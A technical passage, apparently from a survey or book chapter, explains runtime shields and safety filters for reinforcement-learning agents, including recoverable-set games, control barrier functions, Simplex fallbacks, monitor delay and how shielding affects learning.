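Before the system starts, engineers can compute the recoverable set by solving a game in which the system chooses actions and the environment chooses among the outcomes that the model allows. The system wins if the run never reaches an unsafe state. A winning strategy works against every outcome the model allows, so it also works when the environment is random rather than adversarial, and real environments are seldom adversarial.

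The computation has four steps:

1. Combine the specification with the model of the environment, so that each state of the game contains everything needed to judge the rules and to predict what can happen next.
2. Remove all unsafe states.
3. Remove every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome that is already gone.
4. Repeat step 3 until it removes nothing more.

If $W_0$ is the set of safe states, each round computes

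$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \exists a \;\; \forall s' \in E(s,a), \; s' \in W_i \,\}$$

where $E(s,a)$ again contains the possible outcomes of action $a$ in state $s$. The number of states is finite, so the process must stop. From a state removed in round $i$, the environment can force a violation within $i$ steps. In every state that remains, the system has an action whose outcomes all remain too, and it can go on choosing such actions for ever. The remaining states are therefore exactly the recoverable set.

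At run time the monitor looks up whether all the outcomes of the proposed action are in the set, so it doesn't need to search through future states.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues count the level in whole litres, so the safe levels run from 1 to 99. Each second, the level can rise by up to 2 litres with the valve open and fall by up to 1 with it closed.

Suppose the valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98 litres. The three-second rule requires the controller to keep the valve open for one more second. The level may then reach 100, so the first round removes this state. It also removes the state with 99 litres and the same valve history, and the states with 98 or 99 litres where the valve has been open for one second. It removes 1 litre if the valve closed one or two seconds ago, because the tank could run dry before the rule allows the valve to open again.

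The second round works from these removals. With 96 litres in the tank and a valve that opened one second ago, another second could bring the level to 98, which the first round has removed. The state at 96 litres therefore goes too, as does the one at 97. So does the state with 2 litres and a valve that closed one second ago. A third round finds nothing to remove, and the process stops with these states missing:

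| Valve | Time since it moved | Unrecoverable levels |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 1 second | 96 to 99 litres |
| Open | 2 seconds | 98 and 99 litres |
| Closed | 1 second | 1 and 2 litres |
| Closed | 2 seconds | 1 litre |

Once the valve has held its position for three seconds, every level from 1 to 99 litres is recoverable, but some of the controller's choices are still unsafe. If the controller opens the valve, it must wait three seconds before closing it, and inflow at 2 litres a second can add 6 litres in that time. Opening the valve at 93 litres could therefore raise the level to 99, while opening it at 94 could raise it to 100. The monitor must forbid opening the valve above 93 litres.

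Once the controller closes the valve, it must keep it closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. The monitor must therefore forbid closing the valve below 4 litres, so that at least 1 litre remains. It must also make the controller close an open valve at 98 or 99 litres and open a closed one at 1 litre. Between 4 and 93 litres, the agent may open or close the valve freely once three seconds have passed since the last change. If the heater costs least to run at 85 litres, the agent can learn this.

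Alshiekh and colleagues' version of the game has 602 states. One state represents every violation, and another represents any behaviour that the model rules out, such as a rise of 3 litres in a second. The guarantee no longer holds after such behaviour. Most of the states are recoverable, and their program built the whole monitor in less than a second.

They also prove that such a monitor forbids no more than it has to. For every action it rules out, there is an environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far in which taking the action leaves some chance of a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. Permitting the action requires knowing something the model leaves out, for instance that demand never drops to zero during the day.

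This game is small, but the number of states grows quickly. If three tanks shared a pipe and the controller had to consider them together, there would be roughly $600^3$, or 216 million, combinations. However, the model only has to contain what affects the invariant. Another of Alshiekh and colleagues' agents played *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game, from images of the screen. Its two rules were to surface before the oxygen ran out, and not to surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The monitor used the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers, and ignored the enemies, the score and the rest of the picture.

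In a driving simulation, the monitor took two seconds to build, and its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees, so it needed about 23 pixels to turn from heading straight at a wall to driving alongside it. The 60-pixel threshold left plenty of room, and a more exact model would have helped little.

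These examples were easy partly because the relevant variables were few, identifiable and exactly readable. In *Seaquest*, they were read from the simulator's state. A real car would have to estimate its distance from the wall with sensors, and the model would have to allow for the sensors' errors.

### Checking each proposed adaptation

A precomputed game suits a system whose rules and possible surroundings stay the same. In many self-adaptive systems the relevant facts change during operation, so building a new model for each decision makes more sense.

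Cámara, Muccini and Vaidhyanathan, in *Quantitative Verification-Aided Machine Learning*, did this for a science fair in the Italian city of L'Aquila that attracts about 25,000 visitors. Battery-powered sensors count people at venues and cars at car parks. Displays then direct visitors to free spaces. The sensors can make decisions by themselves, report to one central controller, or report to several local ones. These arrangements differ in how much energy they use and how many messages they send. Too many messages congest the network, and too few make the information inaccurate.

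Once a minute, a Q-learning agent proposes one of the three arrangements. A program then builds a model of the sensors, controllers and displays under that arrangement, using forecasts of how busy each sensor will be. The model is a Markov chain in which messages occur at random times but at known average rates. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculates the expected energy use and number of messages over the next ten minutes. If both are within their limits, the system adopts the arrangement and the agent receives a reward. Otherwise the agent receives a penalty and has to propose again.

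Checking one proposal takes less work than searching for the best one, since the model checker has to analyse only the arrangement in front of it. Cámara and colleagues compared the combination with each of its parts over a simulated day, or 1,440 decisions. The numbers of violations were:

| Method | Too many messages | Too few messages | Too much energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 18 | 7 | 8 | 33 |
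| Model checking only | 26 | 3 | 25 | 54 |
| Both | 17 | 6 | 2 | 25 |

Adding the model checker to the learner removed most of the energy violations but almost none of the others. Violations remained because the check limits only *expected* values, which is enough for batteries and network traffic but not for an invariant. The neural network forecasts can also be wrong.

Surprisingly, model checking alone did worse than learning alone, even though it examined all three arrangements every minute and chose the one that looked best. Cámara and colleagues explain that this method could not use the results of one decision to improve the next. If the model overestimates how well an arrangement will perform, model checking alone will keep choosing it, while a learner will detect the poor results. The comparison covers a single simulated day in one application, so the exact numbers matter less than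 the explanation.

### When the verdict comes too late

The environment keeps changing while the monitor evaluates an action. Mallozzi and colleagues' example of the traffic light that turns red during the calculation is an extreme case, but even a short delay makes a verdict less reliable. If the monitor measures the state and then takes $d$ seconds to judge an action, the action starts from the state the system has reached $d$ seconds later. A verdict of "safe" is therefore valid only if the action is safe from every state the environment could have produced in that time.

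A monitor with up-to-date readings can leave the tank's valve open at 97 litres, because the level will be at most 99 a second later. If the reading is a second old, the real level may already be 99. The monitor then has to close the valve at a reading of 96 instead of 98, which leaves the agent two litres less to work with. A delay restricts the agent more in a fast system. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 14 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a monitor with that delay must start braking 54 metres from the cliff instead of 40.

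A delay of this size is realistic. On the rover, *Predictive Varanus* took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event, of which 1.64 went on prediction. This is enough for more than 500 events a second. But Ferrando and colleagues also generated artificial models in which the states were densely connected, and the cost rose steeply:

| States in the model | Preparation | Time per event |
|---|---|---|
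| 10 | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 50 | 1.8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 100 | 25 seconds | 66 milliseconds |
| 200 | 6.5 minutes | 700 to 760 milliseconds |

At 0.7 seconds per event, the monitor cannot keep up with a system that produces ten events a second. After one minute it would have processed about 86 of the 600 events, and its latest verdict would describe the situation 51 seconds earlier. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the delay to their prototype and expect that faster software could replace the predictive part. Checking each event against the model took less than a millisecond throughout.

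The science-fair system had far more time. A decision took about 2 seconds on average, with roughly 1 second for each proposal that the model checker examined and 0.23 seconds for the learner. Even the worst decisions, which needed six corrections, would take less than ten of the sixty seconds available. A two-second delay matters little for battery charge and message counts, but in that time the car would travel its entire 40-metre stopping distance.

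Solving the game in advance avoids most of this runtime computation, because the monitor only has to look up the answer. The table takes memory, however, and must be recomputed whenever the rules or the model change. These requirements are no obstacle for the tank, where the computation takes less than a second, but they may be for a game with 216 million states. The monitor can also reuse work from one step to the next. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2021) reduce the relatively demanding computation of model checking by performing it incrementally on each new input.

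Engineers can also simplify the model. An exact model of a large system makes every check as hard as verifying the system itself, while a model that allows everything takes almost no computation but gives no warning of a broken invariant. A coarse, pessimistic model lies between the two. Checks against it are fast, but it forbids some actions that a slower analysis would have shown to be safe. It can still be the better choice in a fast system, because the slower analysis needs an extra safety margin to cover its delay, and that margin also forbids some actions.

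Even a monitor that is fast on average may miss the deadline on some checks. If the system took the action anyway, its safety would depend on how busy the processor was. The system therefore has to treat a missing verdict as a refusal, and refusing is safe only if it already has another action ready that keeps it in the recoverable set.

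## Preventing the violation: blocked actions, corrected actions and fallback controllers

A car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but they take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor triggers them. The car covers 2 metres during the delay and another $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres while braking, so the monitor must trigger the brakes at least 12 metres before the obstacle. If it triggers them at 11 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 3.2 metres per second.

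Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort methods for preventing unsafe actions by how they change the agent's action. Masking offers the agent only safe actions, replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, and projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. They count a fallback controller as a form of replacement. This section covers fallback controllers separately because they have their own history in aviation and may stay in control for many steps.

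### Offering only safe actions

With masking, the monitor acts before the agent chooses. It checks every action available in the current state and gives the agent only those it has verified as safe. In the hot-water tank, if the valve is closed and the level is 95 litres, the agent's only option is to keep the valve closed.

An agent that chooses at random according to its policy $\pi$ needs new probabilities once some actions are gone. Masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest:

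$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 if the monitor has verified action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a driving agent would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2. If accelerating is unsafe, it holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4.

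Masking requires checking every action at every step, which is easy for a valve with two positions but impossible for an accelerator with infinitely many. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version for continuous actions that scales the agent's whole range down to the safe range, but it works only if both ranges have the same centre. If a car can accelerate by anything from −5 to 5 metres per second squared and only −5 to 0 is safe, the only safe range centred on 0 is the single value 0, so the car could neither speed up nor brake.

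### Replacing an unsafe action

In replacement, the agent chooses an action first, then the monitor checks it and substitutes another only if it is unsafe. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) calls this a post-shield and uses "pre-shield" for masking.

There are several ways to choose the substitute for a blocked action. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and their shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. If no action on the list is safe, the shield picks a safe action itself. Some other designs pick at random from all the safe actions, and others always use the same trusted response, such as full braking.

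A fixed response needs the least computation because the monitor checks only the agent's proposed action and doesn't have to compute a replacement. It also works with software that nobody can modify, since the agent doesn't have to be designed for the monitor. However, the substitute action may have little to do with the agent's goal. For example, the monitor might replace slightly too gentle braking with an emergency stop.

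### Making the smallest correction

Projection looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. For continuous systems, engineers often define "safe" with a control barrier function, a function $h(x)$ of the system's state $x$ that is zero or positive exactly in the states they want to stay in. It works like a safety margin. For the car, a natural choice is the distance $d$ to the obstacle minus the braking distance at the current speed $v$:

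$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{10}$$

At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 10 metres.

The filter then limits how fast the margin may shrink. If the state changes at the rate $f(x) + B(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. It follows that $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. This works as long as, in every safe state, at least one available action satisfies the condition.

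If the agent proposes $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter solves

$$u^* = \underset{u \in U}{\arg\min}\; \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x) + B(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $U$ contains the actions the hardware can carry out. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives both formulas in this form. The condition is linear in $u$, so when $U$ is also defined by linear limits, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

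For the car, the action $u$ is its acceleration and the condition becomes $-v - vu/5 \ge -\alpha h$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and a speed of 10 metres per second. At 20 metres from the obstacle, the condition is $u \le 0$, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 15 metres it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more, and at 10 metres it must brake at the full 5. If the agent already brakes hard enough, the filter leaves its action unchanged.

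The value of $\alpha$ determines when the filter first intervenes. Ignoring brake delay, the car can hold 10 metres per second until it is $10 + 10/\alpha$ metres away, which is 30 metres for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 12 metres for $\alpha = 5$. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a similar parameter to adjust a filter between late, permissive intervention and early, gentle intervention.

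Earlier barrier conditions did not let the margin shrink at all. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) criticises this as too restrictive inside the safe set. For the car, the condition with $\alpha = 0$ requires full braking whenever the car is moving, even if the obstacle is a kilometre away.

Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part, especially if obstacles move. Another form of projection avoids the need for $h$ by planning ahead. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposed action, breaks no rule, and ends in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The system executes the first action and then plans again. If the search fails, it continues with the previous plan, which still ends in that set.

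Small corrections can together produce bad behaviour. The full title of *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) lists three examples: undesired equilibria, unbounded trajectories and limit cycles. An undesired equilibrium is a point other than the goal where the filtered system comes to rest. For example, a robot that heads straight for the middle of a pillar may stop in front of it, because passing on the left or the right would depart equally far from what the agent proposed.

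### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the learned policy with a simple, verified fallback controller. At each step, the monitor predicts where the agent's action would take the system and checks whether the fallback could still keep it safe from there. The action goes ahead only if it could; otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately, while it can still keep the system safe.

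This is the same next-state check that made the car brake 41 metres from the cliff. The monitor can do it by using a stored description of the safe states or by simulating the fallback controller from the predicted state.

The designer also has to decide when to return control to the agent. If the agent regains control as soon as the car is safe again and still steers toward the obstacle, it will trigger the fallback a moment later, and the two controllers may alternate many times a second. Returning control only after the car has gained some extra safety margin prevents this.

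*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known fielded system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which protects human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was calling over the radio for the third time when the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

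Intervening at 12,000 feet would have been safer for this pilot, but it would also interrupt many deliberate dives.

Engineers can't prove what a learned policy will do, just as they can't prove what an unconscious pilot will do. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the assurance mechanism makes no assumption about the main controller, so changing that controller does not require a new safety proof. The pilot case is still only indirect evidence for learned controllers. Researchers have tested filters with learned policies on real hardware, but only in smaller projects. Krasowski and colleagues' survey describes real-world applications as limited, though it includes a small physical racing car. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments with quadrotors (small four-rotor aircraft).

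### Why the policy does not matter

All four responses rest on the kind of proof Lamport used for his buffer. Let $C$ be a set of safe states in which every state has at least one admissible action, meaning an action whose possible outcomes all lie in $C$. The recoverable set is the largest such set.

1. The system starts in $C$.
2. If it is in $C$ at step $t$, an admissible action exists. The system takes an admissible action, so it is still in $C$ at step $t+1$, whatever the environment does.
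3. By induction, the system is in $C$ at every step. Every state in $C$ is safe, so the invariant always holds.

The safety argument does not depend on the policy. Blocking an action, correcting it and switching to a fallback controller differ only in which admissible action the system takes when the policy outputs an inadmissible one.

The proof also works for sets smaller than the recoverable set, which is useful because engineers often can't compute the full set. Könighofer and colleagues note that for continuous systems, the problem of allowing every safe action is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. Using a smaller set keeps the guarantee but blocks some harmless actions.

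The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- **Correct specification.** The invariant must describe the harm that people care about. A monitor that keeps the tank from overflowing does nothing to stop the water from scalding someone. Krasowski and colleagues add that designers often weaken the invariant to leave out collisions that others make unavoidable, so a car can satisfy its specification and still be in a crash.
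- **Sound model.** The model must allow everything the real system can do, including between two checks. If disturbances exceed what the model allows, some protection may remain. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the system still stays within an enlarged version of the safe set. That helps only if the designer has left room between the edge of the set and the actual danger.
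- **Accurate sensing.** Measurements must be correct to within known limits. For a vehicle with cameras this includes the software that recognises obstacles, which is often a neural network too.
- **Timely execution.** The correction must arrive within the delay that the calculation assumed. Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that analyses upcoming decisions while the system runs, but with no upper limit on the computing time. It suits a system that can safely pause and wait for an answer. A moving car cannot.
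- **An available safe action.** The system must start in $C$, and the hardware must be able to carry out an admissible action at every step. If the brakes fail, the set calculated for working brakes is no longer valid.

### The price of caution

More pessimistic assumptions make the monitor act earlier. For the car at 10 metres per second:

| Assumption | Fallback must start at |
|---|---|
| Original values | 12 metres |
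| The sensor may overstate the distance by 1 metre | 13 metres |
| The delay may be 0.5 seconds | 15 metres |
| The wet road may halve the braking power | 22 metres |
| All three | 26 metres |

This has little effect on an open road, but at a blind corner with 12 metres of visibility, the car must be able to stop within that distance. The original values permit 10 metres per second, while the most pessimistic row permits only about 6.3, so the same stretch takes almost 60% longer. On a dry road with a good sensor, all of that extra time is unnecessary.

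Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how often the bad conditions occur and whether the car can detect them. A sensor that reliably detects a wet road would let the monitor use 22 metres when the road is wet and 12 otherwise. If the sensor is unreliable, the monitor has to use 22 metres all the time.

### What comparisons have found

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times. All three methods used the same set of safe states.

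None of the protected agents violated the invariant, while the unprotected ones were still violating it at the end of training. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average and required intervention least often. This is surprising, since a random safe action seems a cruder correction than the nearest safe one.

Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection puts the action at the edge of what is safe, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the agent has almost no choice left. Small rounding errors also left the optimisation without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues recommend against projection unless a suitable barrier function or planner already exists, but they tested only two stabilisation tasks, which is a narrow basis for general advice.

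Later work has made projection look better. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that agents trained with safeguards, but without any adjustment to the training, performed worse than agents trained without safeguards, even when the best action was safe. Agents trained with projection and an added penalty matched those trained without safeguards. Markgraf and colleagues also found that the right adjustments matter more than they had seemed to, because projection hides from the learner how unsafe its proposed action was. So part of the gap in the earlier benchmark probably came from the training method. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents and found that the versions of Simplex with a stored description of the safe states helped learning most.

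These studies mostly compare responses by how well they let an agent learn. A separate problem is that a safe replacement action can leave the agent unable to finish its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses this by choosing among the safe actions according to expected return.

Their agent has a model of its surroundings and a table of Q-values from training. Before each move, the shield checks whether following the policy would keep the agent safe for the next $N$ steps. If not, it copies the Q-values for nearby states and updates them by simulating moves in the model, correcting every unsafe move as the real shield would. The agent then picks the action with the best updated value. An ordinary shield still checks that action before the agent takes it, so a poor prediction can waste time but can't make the agent act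 unsafely.

Jin and colleagues trained the agent on small grids and then changed them. In one test, new obstacles blocked the familiar route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The numbers show the length of the agent's path relative to the shortest one, averaged over several starting points:

| Method | New obstacles | Delayed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that stops the agent | Stuck | 1.00 |
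| Predictive shield, $N=0$ | Stuck | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, $N=1$ | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, $N=2$ | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Retraining on the new grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |

The shield that stops the agent did best at the gate, but only because the gate soon opened. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, the agent should take the detour instead of waiting.

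Looking ahead takes time. With the new obstacles, the predictive shield needed 1.15 seconds per step for $N=1$ and 1.76 seconds for $N=2$, on grids with at most 49 cells. Moving obstacles would also make prediction much less useful. After three steps, an obstacle that moves one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of even the largest grid. A shield with a hard guarantee would have to avoid all of them.

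### Invariants that conflict

Suppose a lorry follows the car so closely that the car must not brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. This is a second invariant, and the car can easily satisfy either one alone. To satisfy both, it has to brake gently, which means it needs 16.7 metres to stop, plus 2 metres for the delay.

If each invariant has its own monitor, both monitors let the car continue at 15 metres, the obstacle monitor because hard braking would still stop the car in time and the lorry monitor because the car is not braking. At 12 metres, the obstacle monitor requires harder braking than the lorry monitor allows. Each monitor is correct about its own invariant, but the last chance to satisfy both was at 18.7 metres. Engineers therefore have to compute one recoverable set for all the invariants together, which can be much smaller than the overlap of the separate sets.

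With barrier functions, the optimisation problem has no solution when the safety conditions conflict with the limits of the hardware. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear systems that show in advance whether a solution exists throughout a region of states.

If a child steps out 15 metres ahead with the lorry close behind, the car cannot satisfy both invariants, and somebody must decide beforehand which one to relax. The designer can keep the obstacle rule as a strict condition and turn the lorry rule into a penalty, so that the car brakes no harder than it needs to. The lorry rule is then no longer an invariant, and anyone making a claim about the system's safety should say so.

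### Fallbacks that are themselves unsafe

A fallback is safe only in certain states. Braking is a good response to an obstacle and a poor one on a railway crossing.

The monitor must therefore check whether this particular fallback, rather than some other controller, can keep the system safe. A skilled driver might be able to swerve around the obstacle from 8 metres away, but if the fallback can only brake, the monitor still has to act at 12 metres. A second fallback that can swerve would give the agent more freedom, but engineers would have to prove under what conditions it works, including that the next lane is empty.

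Sometimes designers can verify a fallback controller for only some of the states the system might reach. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that can still use such a fallback. When the system is outside the verified states, the method rewards the learner for moving closer to them. This makes a violation less likely, but the guarantee applies only within the verified states.

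### Duties to act eventually

Blocking unsafe actions cannot enforce a liveness property, such as the requirement that a car eventually reach its destination, because the car could stay parked without breaking any collision rule.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that enforces such duties by gradually changing the probabilities of the agent's actions. The shield never allows actions it marks as unsafe. Other actions are acceptable for a while but must eventually stop, so the shield makes them less likely each time the agent takes them. It identifies groups of actions that make progress towards a duty. Whenever the agent could take an action from one of these groups but doesn't, the shield makes the actions in that group more likely next time.

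Suppose a factory robot repeatedly passes a junction where it can go to the charger or carry on working. Under its learned policy, it goes to the charger with probability 0.1. The shield adds $\gamma$ to the weight of going to the charger for every earlier pass on which the robot carried on, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the probability of charging after nine such passes is $1.0/1.9$, or about 53%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the robot must go to the charger after 170 passes at the latest, or after 17 if $\gamma = 1$, though it will almost certainly go much sooner.

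A small $\gamma$ keeps the robot close to its original policy, while a large one enforces the duty urgently. The operator can change $\gamma$ at any time, for instance when the battery is low. But a duty that only has to be met "eventually" doesn't prevent a flat battery. To enforce the invariant that the robot never runs out of power, the shield has to include the charge level in the state.

Anand and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated robot and designed it to handle changes during operation. If a motor fails permanently, the shield marks the actions that need it as unsafe and resolves any conflicts this creates. If the failure is temporary, the shield excludes those actions until they work again. Operators can also add duties while the robot is running, but the guarantee then holds only if the robot can fulfil all its duties from its current state. For example, no shield can make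 the robot fulfil a new duty to return to the top of a ramp if it has already rolled down and cannot climb back up.

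## How a monitor changes what the agent learns

Suppose the hot-water tank holds 95 litres, the valve has been shut for a minute, and the agent proposes to open it. The monitor keeps it shut. A second later the agent receives a reward based on how much energy the heater used. This reward is evidence about keeping the valve shut, so it is unclear what the agent should record about opening it.

### Punish the proposal or credit the replacement

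Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to learn from a blocked action. It can record either a punishment or the reward that the replacement action earned. In both cases, the agent also updates its rating of the action that the system carried out.

Suppose the agent rates keeping the valve shut at −20. When the monitor blocks an attempt to open the valve, it keeps the valve shut instead, so both proposals lead to the same reward and the same next state. If the agent credits the blocked attempt with that reward, its rating for opening the valve also moves to −20. The agent then rates both actions equally and may keep proposing to open the valve indefinitely. This is harmless while the monitor is running, but the tank could overflow if someone switches the monitor off.

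If the agent also subtracts 5 points each time the monitor blocks it, its rating for opening the valve falls to −25. The agent learns to keep the valve shut, and no overflow occurs while it learns.

The monitor is still needed when the agent is punished for unsafe actions because, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out, the final policy may still contain them. The agent may never have tried to open the valve at 96 litres, or a later update may raise that action's rating again. Once the agent stops proposing an action, it stops being punished for it, which is apparently why the Pong agent returned to its catastrophic action.

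Masking avoids the choice because the agent never proposes an unsafe action. But the agent's network still computes a preference for opening the valve at 95 litres, and no experience of that action corrects it. The monitor therefore has to stay on after masked training too.

### Different mistakes with the same reward

Crediting the replacement causes a further problem when actions are continuous. In the earlier example, a car 15 metres from an obstacle had to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or more. If the agent proposes to brake at 2, hold its speed or accelerate at 5, projection turns all three into braking at 2.5, so they earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. An agent that proposes to accelerate at 5 and then tries 4.9 gets the same reward, so it cannot tell whether accelerating less or more is better.

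A common remedy is to penalise the agent in proportion to the size of the correction. With a weight of 1, the three proposals lose 0.5, 2.5 and 7.5 points, so the agent earns more as its proposals move towards the safe range. A constant penalty would take the same amount from all three. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than constant penalties or no penalty. They also cite a later study that confirmed this on real quadrotors.

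Some researchers instead make the projection part of the policy, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how the corrected action changes with the proposal. For the car, the corrected action doesn't change, so the algorithm gets no signal for improving the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same whether the projection belongs to the policy or to the environment. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, but with suitable penalties this design matched or beat the other in a range of tasks.

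### When a shielded agent still converges

Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values if the environment is a fixed Markov decision process and the agent explores enough. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield can preserve this result, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the shield carries out when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$, the combined process has

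$$T_\phi(s,a,s') = T(s,\phi(s,a),s') \quad\text{and}\quad R_\phi(s,a) = R(s,\phi(s,a))$$

To the agent, this is an environment where trying to open the valve at 95 litres has no effect. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes also converges on this one. A fixed penalty for blocked actions changes $R_\phi$ but doesn't affect convergence.

The agent must be able to observe everything the shield's decision depends on. If it observes the water level but not the time since the valve last moved, the shield will sometimes block it from opening the valve at 50 litres for reasons it cannot observe. The process is then no longer Markov from the agent's point of view.

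The replacement rule must also stay the same over time. If a shield replaces a blocked acceleration with full braking in the morning and gentle braking in the afternoon, the value of proposing to accelerate changes twice a day, and the agent's estimate has no fixed target. The replacement may be random, but its probabilities must not change over time.

Some attractive designs do not meet this condition. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) suggests replacing a blocked action with the safe action that has the highest Q-value. The agent's Q-values change as it learns, so the replacement rule changes too. Learning may still succeed, but this proof no longer guarantees it. The same applies to a shield that updates its model of the environment during training. In both cases the invariant still holds as long as every replacement is safe.

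### Whether filtering lowers the best possible return

A convergence proof doesn't establish how good the final policy will be. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that blocking actions need not reduce performance, although many researchers have assumed that it must. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that leaves an action unchanged if that action is certain to keep the system in the recoverable set, and otherwise replaces it with one that is certain to do so.

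The result follows from two observations. Every policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter, so a filtered agent cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The filter also leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so a filtered agent that finds this policy earns its full return. Therefore

$$V^*_{\text{filtered}}(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

for every state $s$ in the recoverable set, where $V^*$ is the highest expected return from that state. The system must start in this set and keep the same filter after training, because the learned policy may still propose unsafe actions.

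In the theorem, a blocked action earns the reward of the action that replaces it, and no punishment is needed. Adding a punishment wouldn't lower the highest achievable return, since the best safe policy never triggers the filter. However, the theorem describes only the best policy, while punishments mainly affect how quickly the agent learns and how it behaves without the filter.

The comparison is with the best *safe* policy, so a filtered agent can still earn less reward than one that takes dangerous shortcuts. A filter that blocks more than necessary can also lower the return, for example by ruling out the water level at which the heater runs most cheaply.

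Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot with more than 40 continuous observations. Exact methods for computing the recoverable set don't scale beyond about six dimensions, so the team trained neural networks to approximate it. They tested two filters. One relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and checked whether the robot could stop safely.

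The first filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The second allowed none in five training runs on each task. With either filter, the final return was at least as high as without one. In the task where the robot had to drive fast circles inside a walled square, it also learned much faster with the second filter, probably because it spent less time hitting the wall. Neither filter was known to be perfect, so these results are consistent with the theorem but do not directly test it.

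*FAITH* (2026) uses the same separation. Its policy learns only from the task reward while its actions pass through a filter, and a separate part of the system learns about safety. The paper's equivalence result also assumes a fixed and perfect filter, but the filter used in practice is learned.

### The WiseML experiment

In 2019, Mallozzi and colleagues ran an early test of how a monitor affects learning. Their agent had to cross a simulated grid from one corner to the opposite corner. A wall with a door divided the grid into two rooms, and water covered a quarter of the free cells. Stepping into water killed the agent and sent it back to the start. With the light off, the agent could not see hazards such as water in the next room, so it had to find a switch beside the door.

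Five monitors enforced hand-written rules. One stopped the agent from stepping into water. The others required the agent to keep the light on, switch the light on before entering a room, use the switch if the light was off, and open a closed door. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for dying, 0.1 for each blocked violation, and 0.005 for each step.

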